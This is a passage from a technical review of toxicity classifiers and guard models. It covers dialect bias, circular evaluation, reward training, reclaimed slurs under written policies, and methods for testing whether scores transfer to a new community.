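| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 43.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 45.3% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity scores fell sharply for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans disappeared. But the continuations of prompts about religion became much less like ordinary text, and Faal and colleagues don't explain why. The model may have learned to avoid words that usually follow a religion's name, but the perplexity figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

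The experiment doesn't show whether the identity tasks affected the results in the table, because the researchers never trained a language model with the simpler classifier as the reward. Low toxicity scores also don't show that the model still writes about the people in the prompt. The model continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with a harmless sentence about a film studio. That may be a reasonable continuation, but a model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned a minority would get equally good scores.

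### When the same tool labels, trains and grades

Perspective scored the outputs in this experiment, which also had no human raters. The reward came from a classifier that, like DeepMind's output filter, was trained on Jigsaw's labels, so it probably shared many of Perspective's biases.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular use of Perspective in toxicity research. Researchers train models on data labeled with Perspective's scores, test those models against Perspective's scores or benchmarks based on them, and then use Perspective to grade language models that the labels helped to train. An error in the scores can go undetected because every test contains the same error. The paper gives examples of this pattern but doesn't measure how much it distorts results.

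A simple calculation shows how the distortion can arise. Imagine that a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 80 are toxic. The classifier flags 40 of these and misses the other 40, which express contempt politely. It also flags 60 harmless replies that mention minorities or use dialect. If training removes every flagged reply and changes nothing else, the results look like this:

| | Before training | After training |
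|---|---|---|
| Replies that the classifier flags | 10% | 0% |
| Replies that are toxic | 8% | 4.4% |
| Harmless replies about minorities or in dialect that the classifier would flag | 6% | 0% |

Training would look completely successful if researchers measured it with the same classifier. Human raters would find that more than half of the original problem remained, but they too could miss the loss of harmless replies if they judged only what the model still wrote. Researchers would also have to count the harmless replies that the model had stopped writing.

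Like *Fine-Grained Human Feedback*, *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used Perspective for both training and evaluation. Its reward was 1 minus Perspective's score, and it reported two toxicity measures that also depend on Perspective.

A model benefits less from errors in the classifier that rewards it if a different classifier grades it. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) trained chat models with a hate-speech classifier as the reward and graded them with Perspective. For RedPajama 3B, an open model, the share of toxic completions fell by about a quarter. This is a much smaller drop than in the experiments above, but the models, prompts and measures also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that using the same tool for reward and grading exaggerated those results. Training RedPajama 3B on example replies that argue against hate reduced toxicity more than the reward did.

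Still, a separate grader helps only if it works on the texts it grades. The Hugging Face tutorial uses an English hate-speech classifier as the reward. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) and *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) follow its example and grade the English outputs with da-electra-hatespeech-detection. This model detects offensive Danish, according to its model card, Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*. Its developers built it on a Danish language model and trained it on social media posts labelled in collaboration with Danmarks Radio, the Danish public broadcaster.

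*Dr. Post-Training* correctly describes the grader as independent of the reward, but the grader's scores for English have no clear meaning without a separate test. The grader may recognise English swearwords, which Danes also use online, but miss most other abuse. The two papers mainly compare training methods, so a poor grader may have affected all the methods alike, but it could also have given better scores to whichever method avoided swearing most.

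The tutorial's results are modest. On 400 toxic prompts, the mean toxicity score fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for one with 6 billion. The second reduction is about the size of the sampling error. Hugging Face also warns of bias in toxicity classifiers and advises developers to compare the fairness and diversity of a model's outputs before using it.

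*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) has a more careful check. It trains a language model with probes, simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the model's internal state. It then tests two probes trained on separate data and never used as a training signal, and two more trained from scratch on the changed model. If the unused probes still recognise toxic text, the model hasn't merely learned to evade the original ones. These tests can reveal errors specific to one probe, but if the raters labelled harmless dialect as toxic, all the probes may reproduce the mistake.

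### Evidence of harm to particular groups

Many toxicity classifiers are known to give higher scores to harmless text that is in dialect or mentions minorities, and the experiments above show that reinforcement learning can lower a model's toxicity scores very effectively. Together with the formula, this implies that a biased reward should make some harmless replies rarer. But none of these experiments counted harmless replies in AAE or about gay people before and after training. Researchers have directly measured losses of quality in AAE for filters and steering methods, but the harm from using toxicity scores as rewards is still an inference.

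The closest evidence on rewards comes from reward models, which developers train on people's choices between two replies to predict which reply people would prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher. The researchers then translated the prompts and replies into AAE, using grammar and spelling rules that AAE speakers had checked, and ran the test again.

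All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Their accuracies on the original versions were between 70% and 89%. One model scored a refusal higher than a reply that revealed the PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the revealing reply higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

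The reward models also gave the AAE translations lower scores than the originals, whether or not the reply was good. Even when the prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models preferred replies in white-aligned English. Training a language model with such rewards would therefore encourage it to answer AAE speakers in white-aligned English.

This preference may be partly due to unnatural text. AAE speakers rated the naturalness of similar translations at only 3 out of 5, and the rules produced spellings such as "uploat" for "upload". When Mire and colleagues compared 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six reward models gave higher scores to white-aligned English, nine gave higher scores to AAE, and two showed no significant difference. But most of these human-written texts were social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score. The study therefore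 provides better evidence of lower accuracy on AAE than of a general bias against it, and even the accuracy finding relies on the assumption that translating a prompt doesn't change which reply people prefer.

Whether a chatbot should answer in AAE is a separate question. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. So some users may prefer the replies that the reward models score higher, but nobody benefits if a model becomes worse at recognising a request for someone else's PIN.

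The study doesn't test toxicity classifiers, which have a different task and different training labels. The researchers also didn't train any language model with the rewards, so the effect on a finished chatbot is again an inference. That effect would depend on b and on how much the rewards differ between replies to the same prompt, which accuracy doesn't measure.

### Preference models and written rules

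Using toxicity scores as rewards may be outdated, since developers now train chatbots with human preferences and written rules instead. Mire and colleagues describe training on preferences as the last stage in developing many language models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) mention developers who added rule-based reward models or data with extra safety labels because general preferences were not enough.

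Researchers, however, still use toxicity classifiers as rewards. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences, with a reward that combines a BERT classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless with a measure of how well it preserves the original meaning. The second part lowers the reward if the model drops the sentence's topic, which a toxicity score alone doesn't do. Like *Dr. Post-Training* and *A Snapshot of Influence*, *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new training method on toxicity reduction.

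These papers show that researchers still use toxicity scores as rewards in experiments, but not whether any commercial chatbot is trained this way. The survey by Hartmann and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because it has categories for filtering and evaluation but doesn't count rewards separately. The objection is therefore plausible for large developers, but the evidence here doesn't confirm it.

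Training on general preferences may also do little to reduce toxicity. Li and colleagues trained four models with up to seven billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Perspective's toxicity scores for the models' outputs rose slightly after the models were trained to imitate the preferred replies, then fell after PPO or DPO, so the net change was negligible.

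The training data may explain this result. Of the preferred replies, 5.7% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so models that imitated the preferred replies learned from some toxic text, and the comparisons provided only a weak signal against it. The same training raised the rate at which models agreed with stereotyped statements from less than 40% to over 80%. A toxicity classifier may well miss such agreement when it is polite. However, these were small models trained on one early dataset, and developers who collect preferences specifically about abuse could get very different results.

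A question put to a language model can replace the classifier. *ZYN* (2023) asked Flan-T5, a language model from Google, "Does this text contain toxic speech?" and based the reward on its answer. Two separate hate-speech classifiers detected less hate in the outputs after training. The question didn't define "toxic", so the word's meaning depended on what Flan-T5 had learned. A developer could add a definition, or an exception for reclaimed slurs, by editing the question, which is much easier than relabelling a dataset.

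But the judging model's answer still becomes a number in the same formula. If its reward for harmless replies in AAE is 0.3 lower than for equivalent replies in white-aligned English, the optimum at b = 0.1 makes the AAE replies 20 times less likely relative to the others. This is true whether the number comes from crowd workers' labels, human preferences or a written rule.

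## From forum comments to chatbots: guard models and written policies

A hostile forum user usually insults someone directly, whereas a chatbot user asks for something, as in "Please write a cheerful song about why women shouldn't vote" (an invented example). The request is polite, but the answer could be hateful. Forum comments contain few such requests, so a classifier trained on them has little chance to learn to recognize them. Many developers now use guard models, which are language models that check whether a text breaks a written policy.

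### Comment classifiers on chatbot requests

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested older classifiers on 10,166 requests that people sent to an online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the requests, with some help from automatic tools, and found 7.1% of them toxic. The toxic requests included jailbreaks, which try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules and often look harmless.

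| Classifier | Share of flags that were right | Share of toxic requests found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 0.21 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 0.35 |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 0.12 |

Judging from its figures, Perspective correctly flagged about 10 of some 360 toxic requests. HateBERT flagged most of them, but only because it flagged most requests of any kind. Its flags were correct slightly less often than random flags would have been.

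Perspective's low scores were still informative. To save labour, Lin and colleagues treated requests that scored below about 0.04 as harmless, because only one of 48 toxic requests in a trial had scored that low. In the first batch, 39% scored higher. A threshold of 0.04 would catch nearly all the toxic requests, but if 7.1% of the batch was toxic, fewer than one in five flags would be correct. As with the British tweets, Perspective's ranking transferred better than the threshold its developers recommended.

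The researchers also trained the same model, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on Jigsaw's comments had an F1 of 0.28 and recognised 4.7% of the jailbreaks. Training on abuse aimed at chatbots gave an F1 of 0.52, and combining six older datasets gave only 0.43. The version trained on ToxicChat's own training half reached 0.72 and recognised 83.5% of the jailbreaks. Since the model was the same each time, the differences come from the data. But the same four people labelled ToxicChat's training and test halves, so part of the last version's advantage may come from learning their definition of toxicity rather than from training on the new kind of text.

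### How a guard model works

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is trained on labeled examples but is not given the policy behind the labels. Changing the policy means collecting new labels and retraining the classifier.

A guard model can take the policy as part of its input. A program puts the policy and the text into one prompt and asks whether the text breaks the policy. The model then writes a verdict, sometimes with its reasoning, or the program calculates a probability from the model's preference for one answer over the other. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe this second method for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. If the model gives the possible next words "Yes" and "No" the raw scores y and n, the probability of a violation is

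exp(y) ÷ [exp(y) + exp(n)]

If y is 2 higher than n, the result is 0.88. This measures the weight the model gives to "Yes" relative to "No", not the share of a community that would object to the text. Like Perspective's scores, it needs calibration.

With this design, a gaming forum can permit trash talk between players by adding a sentence to its policy. The experiment that gave ChatGPT each subreddit's rules used the same idea. However, some guard models have fixed definitions, and others accept a new policy only in part.

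| Guard model | Where the definition comes from | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 fixed hazard categories | Safe or unsafe, with a category |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 13 kinds of harm covered in training | Whether a request is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Fixed categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
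| ShieldGemma (Google) | A policy in the prompt | Probability of a violation |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba) | Built-in categories and an optional written policy | A category, with an explanation |
| DynaGuard | Rules in the prompt | Pass or fail |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | A policy in the prompt | A verdict, with reasoning |

*UniGuard* (2026) still uses Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and DynaGuard as baselines. A guard model may not apply a policy that is put in its prompt. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard kept using its own categories when given a policy as context. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that guard models for images often recognise risky content without reliably following a changed policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) combines built-in categories with written policies by letting users adjust the categories in ordinary language.

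Guard models also differ greatly in size. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard has 117 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion at a time, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The model in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has 0.3 billion parameters and also takes definitions in its input. The paper reports that the model's accuracy is close to that of guard models 23 to 90 times as large.

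Human labels still matter when a model classifies text using a written policy. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements on labelling tasks. Those experts' habits in applying a policy may therefore carry over when the model applies policies written by other people.

### Reclaimed slurs under a written policy

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test for this approach, because the same word can be an attack or a greeting. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation) and four general language models, including GPT-4o, with Perspective for comparison. They used the 300 posts from *IYKYK*, which members of the targeted groups had labelled. They classed each slur as reclaimed or derogatory by majority vote of the annotators, and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

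They measured agreement with this verdict by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two judges would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If a system called 59% of the posts reclaimed, as the annotators did, it would agree with them on 52% of posts by chance (0.59² + 0.41²). The systems' kappas, pooled over the three slurs, lay between −0.10 and 0.30, which at those label rates would mean agreement on between 47% and 66% of the posts. A program that called every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

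Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it came from, but WildGuard did worst and flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, for which nearly every kappa was negative.

Llama Guard 3 can depart from its own written policy. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". Chance and Chang argue that this definition, read faithfully, excludes reclaimed slurs. But the model flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word, nearly always under that category.

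#### Adding an exception

ShieldGemma's policy lists racial slurs as violations. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the policy, F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The probability of a violation that the model assigned fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart.

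Most of the posts are reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74. A system can therefore gain a lot on this measure just by flagging less, which supports their caution.

The larger fall for reclaimed uses may not reflect any improvement, because the same change in log-odds has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. Lowering the log-odds by 0.6 takes a probability of 0.5 down to 0.35, a fall of 0.15, but takes 0.9 down to 0.83, a fall of 0.07. If derogatory posts started nearer the top of the scale, the added statement could have produced the reported pattern without changing the order of any two posts. Comparing the AUC before and after the change would show whether the order had improved.

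Adding definitions to the prompt also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3 and for the fourth general model, a small Llama trained on chatbot conversations. The definitions also changed the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. An explanation that uses the policy's terms is therefore poor evidence that the policy determined the verdict.

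Chance and Chang report that Omni-Moderation wrote explanations and responded to the definitions, which is puzzling because OpenAI describes its moderation service as a set of trained classifiers that take no policy as input.

#### How far the test reaches

With only 100 posts per slur, the kappa for each one is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction. That is enough to show that agreement was poor, but not which of two similar systems is better. Most of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may reflect more accurately how communities use these words.

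The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the targeted group when they decided whether a slur was reclaimed, but the basic prompt for the models doesn't mention this assumption. Without it, a model could reasonably reach a different verdict, since the author might be a hostile outsider. The annotators also agreed so little with each other that another panel might have produced different majority labels. A low kappa here therefore reflects missing information and unstable labels as well as the models' errors.

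WildGuard's result needs particular care because its developers built it to judge whether users' requests to chatbots are harmful, and tweets usually aren't requests. Flagging every reclaimed slur makes it unsuitable for moderating these posts, but is little evidence of how it handles the requests it was built for. Chance and Chang accept this, but reply that platforms increasingly reuse such tools outside their original setting.

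### Newer guard models on Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested newer models on posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Their data includes 1,000 random posts with text and images. The researchers judged that 2.7% of these posts violated Bluesky's policy, which covers pornography and self-harm as well as rudeness, threats and intolerance. The table compares two guard models with the general models they are based on.

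| Model and policy | Posts flagged | Share of flags that were right | Share of violations found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 11.5% | 9% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 16% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 30% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 7% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 22% | 88% | 0.35 |

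Both guard models did worse than their general counterparts. The gap in the first row partly reflects different definitions, since the labels were based on Bluesky's rules rather than Llama Guard's categories, but supplying Bluesky's policy closed only a third of the gap. Shieldstral, which flagged a third of all posts, had the more surprising result because its developers trained it to work with different policies.

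The random sample contained only about 27 violations, so the exact scores could easily change with another sample. Llama 4 is also much larger than Llama Guard 4, which may explain part of its advantage. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-safeguard beat the much larger general model gpt-5-thinking when both had to apply several policies at once, but did marginally worse on ToxicChat, so those tests don't show a general rule either.

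The written policy affected the results. On 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% with its own categories and 4.5% with Bluesky's policy. For the general models, adding detailed rules to a bare list of labels roughly halved flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best general model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

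Two models can still apply the same policy differently. One vulgar post told Christ, and the reader, to perform a sexual act. Gemma 4 classified it as intolerance because it targeted Christians' religious feelings, while Qwen 3.5 classified it as only rude. In other cases, Gemma 4 classified a post as rude, but Qwen 3.5 found it acceptable under one of the policy's exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed those cases and agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of them. A more capable model can't settle such cases by following the policy more closely, because the people who apply the policy disagree about what it requires.

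### Dialect in requests for images

A policy also can't help much if the model misunderstands the text. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested safety filters for image generators for this kind of failure. The researchers had GPT-5.4 translate 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless image requests from standard American English into each of five other varieties of English. None of the three text filters they tested was a guard model with a written policy. Two of the filters, NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation service, made opposite errors.

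| Variety of English | Harmless requests that NSFW-T flagged | Toxic requests that OpenAI's service flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African-American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

The NSFW-T filter wrongly flagged twice as many harmless requests in African American English (AAE) as in standard English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. A request for a photograph of an unmade bed and a laptop scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE. But the false positive rate for Jamaican English was half that for standard English, so the filter didn't penalise every non-standard dialect.

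To check whether any unusual spelling would have the same effect, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard English requests until they differed from the originals as much as the translations did, as measured by an independent language model. The errors hardly changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, which suggests that it responded to features of the dialects. The evidence is less clear for OpenAI's service, which flagged 4.6 percentage points fewer toxic requests in Jamaican English, because typing errors alone produced a fall of 2.8 points. The service also missed 70% of the toxic requests in standard English, so dialect accounts for only a small part of its failure to detect them.

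The translations are the study's main weakness. No native speakers wrote or checked them, and spellings such as "da window" may exaggerate how people write. The researchers translated the requests back into standard English and found almost no change in meaning or toxicity, but this check can't show whether the dialect versions were natural.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report that two small chatbots refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused when the instruction was in AAE. Here too, the researchers used constructed dialect.

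More varied training data may be a better remedy than a new policy. Kim, Choi and Kim trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone, and its false positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When dialect examples made up 1% of the training data, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. That result is probably too optimistic, because the harmless requests came from a collection of photo captions and the toxic ones from a safety benchmark, so the classifier could have learned to tell the two collections apart. Its accuracy of nearly 100% suggests that the task was much easier than moderating real requests.

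Errors in trained classifiers also matter to developers who use guard models, because the two often work together. Majumdar and colleagues spent up to $49 to judge 4,000 Bluesky posts under the full policy with Gemini 3.5, or about 1.2 cents per post. Moderators would have to read 5.1 million English tweets a day to catch most of the hate, and judging just those tweets at that price would cost about $60,000 a day. OpenAI reduces the expense in areas such as self-harm by running small, fast classifiers first and passing on only the content they select. If the first classifier misses a harmful message because of the dialect it is written in, the model with the policy never receives that message.

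### What changing the policy can fix

A written policy is most useful when a classifier's definition differs from a community's. A site that wants to remove hate speech but permit swearing can write that into its policy. Perspective's users had to choose among six fixed scores, including identity attack and profanity, and couldn't change the definitions behind them. A policy can also explain a new code word, such as "Skype" used as a slur, before anyone has collected examples of it. OpenAI recommends its model for such quickly changing harms, but says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. A large platform with a stable policy may therefore do better with a trained classifier, and a small forum with a guard model.

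When violations are rare, many flags can still be wrong even after the policy is rewritten. With Bluesky's full policy, 55% of Gemini 3.5's flags on random posts were right. If violations were ten times rarer and the model's error rates stayed the same, only about 11% would be right. Stricter wording can reduce wrong flags, but it may also miss more violations, as a higher threshold does.

A written policy also doesn't supply information that is missing from the text. It can permit members of a group to use a reclaimed slur, but the model can't apply that rule unless the developer also supplies the conversation or some information about the speaker. With dialect, the model itself lacks the knowledge, and an instruction to treat African American English fairly may not be enough if the model misreads the sentence.

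Putting the policy in the prompt also lets its author decide what counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues see this as an improvement in one respect, because the definition is explicit, but they note that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. This matters because adding one exception to ShieldGemma's policy changed the scores of both reclaimed and derogatory posts. A platform that made such an edit between two annual reports could record a fall in hate speech even if its users had written the same posts.

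## How to test transfer before using a score, and what to do when it fails

Developers usually test a classifier on texts held back from its own dataset. Yin and Zubiaga point out that this assumes future texts will resemble those in the dataset. A test of transfer instead uses the new community's texts and its members' judgements of them.

### Choosing the texts

The first step is to name the community and the decision that depends on the score. Raters on a gaming forum should answer the question its moderators face, such as "Should we remove this comment?", because a rater might call a comment toxic and still want to keep it.

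The next step is to sample texts from the whole range of scores. If only 3% of comments are toxic, a random sample of 900 will contain about 27 toxic ones, too few to measure much. A sample of only high-scoring comments shows how many flags are right but not what the classifier missed. One solution, described by Wu and Resnick, is to label more texts from the rarer score ranges and then weight the labels by how often each range occurs.

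Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments, and members label 300 from each of three score bands.

| Score | Comments on the forum | Labelled | Labelled toxic | Estimated toxic comments on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 90,000 | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 8,000 | 300 | 45 | 1,200 |
| Above 0.7 | 2,000 | 300 | 150 | 1,000 |

The forum therefore has about 3,100 toxic comments, a base rate of 3.1%. With a threshold of 0.7, half of the flags are right (the precision), and the classifier flags 32% of the toxic comments (the recall) and 1% of the harmless ones. Without the weights, the same labels would give a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 21%. As a rough check of calibration, the table also shows that only half of the comments that score above 0.7 are toxic.

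The recall is much less certain than the precision. The sample from the lowest band contained only three toxic comments, each representing 300 others, so the true number in that band could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 2,600. The recall could then be anywhere from 21% to 42%. Neyman allocation, a sampling method Wu and Resnick mention, gives more labels to bands that are large or have mixed labels. In this example, it would assign about 630 of the 900 labels to the lowest band. That would improve the estimate of the base rate but leave only about 70 labels for measuring precision.

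### Choosing the raters

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured how much labels depend on who provides them. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Latinos, and had GPT-4o write a harmful and a harmless conversation around each. After removing poor conversations, they had 6,822 items. Three members of the group the post was about and three outsiders rated each item's toxicity from 1 to 5.

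Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the items. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews. In posts about Asians, they more often missed harm that members recognised.

Some of this disagreement would have occurred even between two panels from the same group. If 70% of a group would call a post toxic, a majority of three random members will do so 78% of the time, so two such panels will disagree on about a third of posts like this. A majority of nine would call the post toxic 90% of the time. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many raters per text are best for comparing models reliably. On a toxicity dataset, the number rose from 9 to 20 when the calculation accounted for raters' behaviour across texts.

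The raters should also see the conversation, as the moderators would. In *ModelCitizens*, adding a conversation changed the labels of some posts about Muslims, women and Black people from harmless to toxic, while for the other groups most label changes were from toxic to harmless.

Until someone shows otherwise, a language model asked to answer as a member of a minority is a poor substitute for real raters from that group, even if it saves money. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' predicted ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with real ratings from each group. Without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models came closest to White, college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved models trained to follow instructions closer to majority groups but further from minority groups, especially when rating offensiveness.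 The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better, but the larger models in the test had the same problem.

### How many texts each group needs

An overall false positive rate of 1% can hide a rate of 20% for one dialect, so each group and dialect needs its own measurement. For a random sample of harmless texts, the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

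where p is the expected false positive rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To measure a rate of 5% to within two percentage points, a developer needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02², or about 456 harmless texts per group. A margin of one point would require four times as many.

Comparing two groups is harder because both measurements are uncertain. With 456 texts in each group and rates of about 5%, the margin of error for the difference is 2.8 points, so the test could easily miss a difference between 5% and 7%.

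The formula doesn't apply directly to the sample spread across score bands, because some of its texts are weighted much more heavily than others. The simplest design uses that sample for precision, recall and calibration, and adds a random sample from each group for the false positive rate. If speakers of a dialect write 2% of a forum's comments, a general random sample would need more than 20,000 comments to include enough of theirs. Asking speakers to contribute their own posts takes less work, but volunteers may write differently from other speakers.

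Many organisations can afford labelling on this scale. Suvarna and colleagues paid 828 raters at least $16 an hour for about 25 to 28 minutes each. If each rater did one session, the 40,000 ratings cost about $6,000, or 15 cents each, before recruitment fees. At that price, nine ratings for each of 456 texts would cost about $600. Members of a small community may be harder to recruit and deserve higher pay, but their ratings would still cost little compared with training a language model.

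### Extra tests for filters and rewards

A developer who uses the score to filter training data should also check what the filter removes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of web pages from August 2024. They identified the people mentioned in the text, looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, and calculated the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

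| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The word list removed nearly twice as large a share of mentions of women as of men, while Perspective removed almost equal shares from all four groups. The quality filter removed far more than any toxicity filter, and it removed a larger share of mentions of men than of women. A developer who checks only the toxicity filter may therefore miss the larger change to the data.

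Wikidata covers mostly well-known people, so this method can't detect the loss of ordinary posts in a dialect. The counts also don't show whether the removed text was abusive, so members of each group have to read some of it. If 80 of 200 randomly chosen removals are harmless, about 40% of all removals for that group were mistakes, with a margin of about seven percentage points. The developer can then raise the threshold or restore the harmless texts. Outsiders can rarely run this check because, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, most developers no longer publish their filters or the results.

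With an output filter, the developer should also measure how often each group's harmless requests lead to a refusal. The developer can have speakers write the same requests in their own dialect and in standard English, so that differences in topic don't affect the comparison. If the system discards a blocked reply and generates another, the user never sees a refusal, so the developer should record every discarded draft. People should also label some of the replies that passed, to find abuse the filter missed.

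A classifier used as a reward needs new human labels throughout training. In the earlier example, a test before training would probably miss a rare kind of nonsense that the classifier scored as harmless. Once training has raised the nonsense to 4% of replies, a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing at least one example. A developer who labels a sample at regular intervals can therefore stop training before nonsense makes up most replies.

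The developer can check whether harmless replies have become rarer by giving the model the same prompts before and after training and having people count the replies that use the dialect or mention the group.

Any automatic grader should be independent of the reward. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, and otherwise calibrated classifiers that anyone can download. They also want researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions.

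### Comparing the repairs

If the test fails, the best repair depends on the kind of error.

| Repair | What it can correct | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold or calibration curve | A different base rate, or a generally stricter or more lenient community | A few hundred local labels |
| Further training | Unfamiliar words, topics and norms | Usually thousands of labels |
| Models of individual raters | A majority label that hides disagreement | Many ratings, linked to the people who gave them |
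| Added context | Texts whose meaning depends on the speaker or conversation | Context for both the labels and every new text |

#### A new threshold or calibration curve

Changing the threshold is the easiest repair, because it needs no labels beyond those from the test. On the example forum, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 would raise recall from 32% to 71%, but only 22% of the flags would be correct. If the moderators can't accept either threshold, recalibration won't help, because it doesn't change the order of the scores, and neither does the odds correction for a new base rate.

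A calibration curve can also become outdated. Wu and Resnick fitted theirs to comments from August 2021 and used it to estimate toxicity in 2022. Their simulations showed that a wrong assumption about what has stayed the same can produce a large error. Developers should therefore label a new sample from time to time.

#### Further training

Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, on about 6,150 of their items and tested it on 669 others. The table shows how often the model agreed with members of the targeted group.

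| Labels used for further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Members' labels | 75.2% |

The model trained on members' labels also did better than existing tools, including OpenAI's o4-mini (69.7%), OpenAI's moderation service (63.6%) and Perspective (58.6%). About 40% of the items were toxic, so a program that labeled every item harmless would be right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Perspective.

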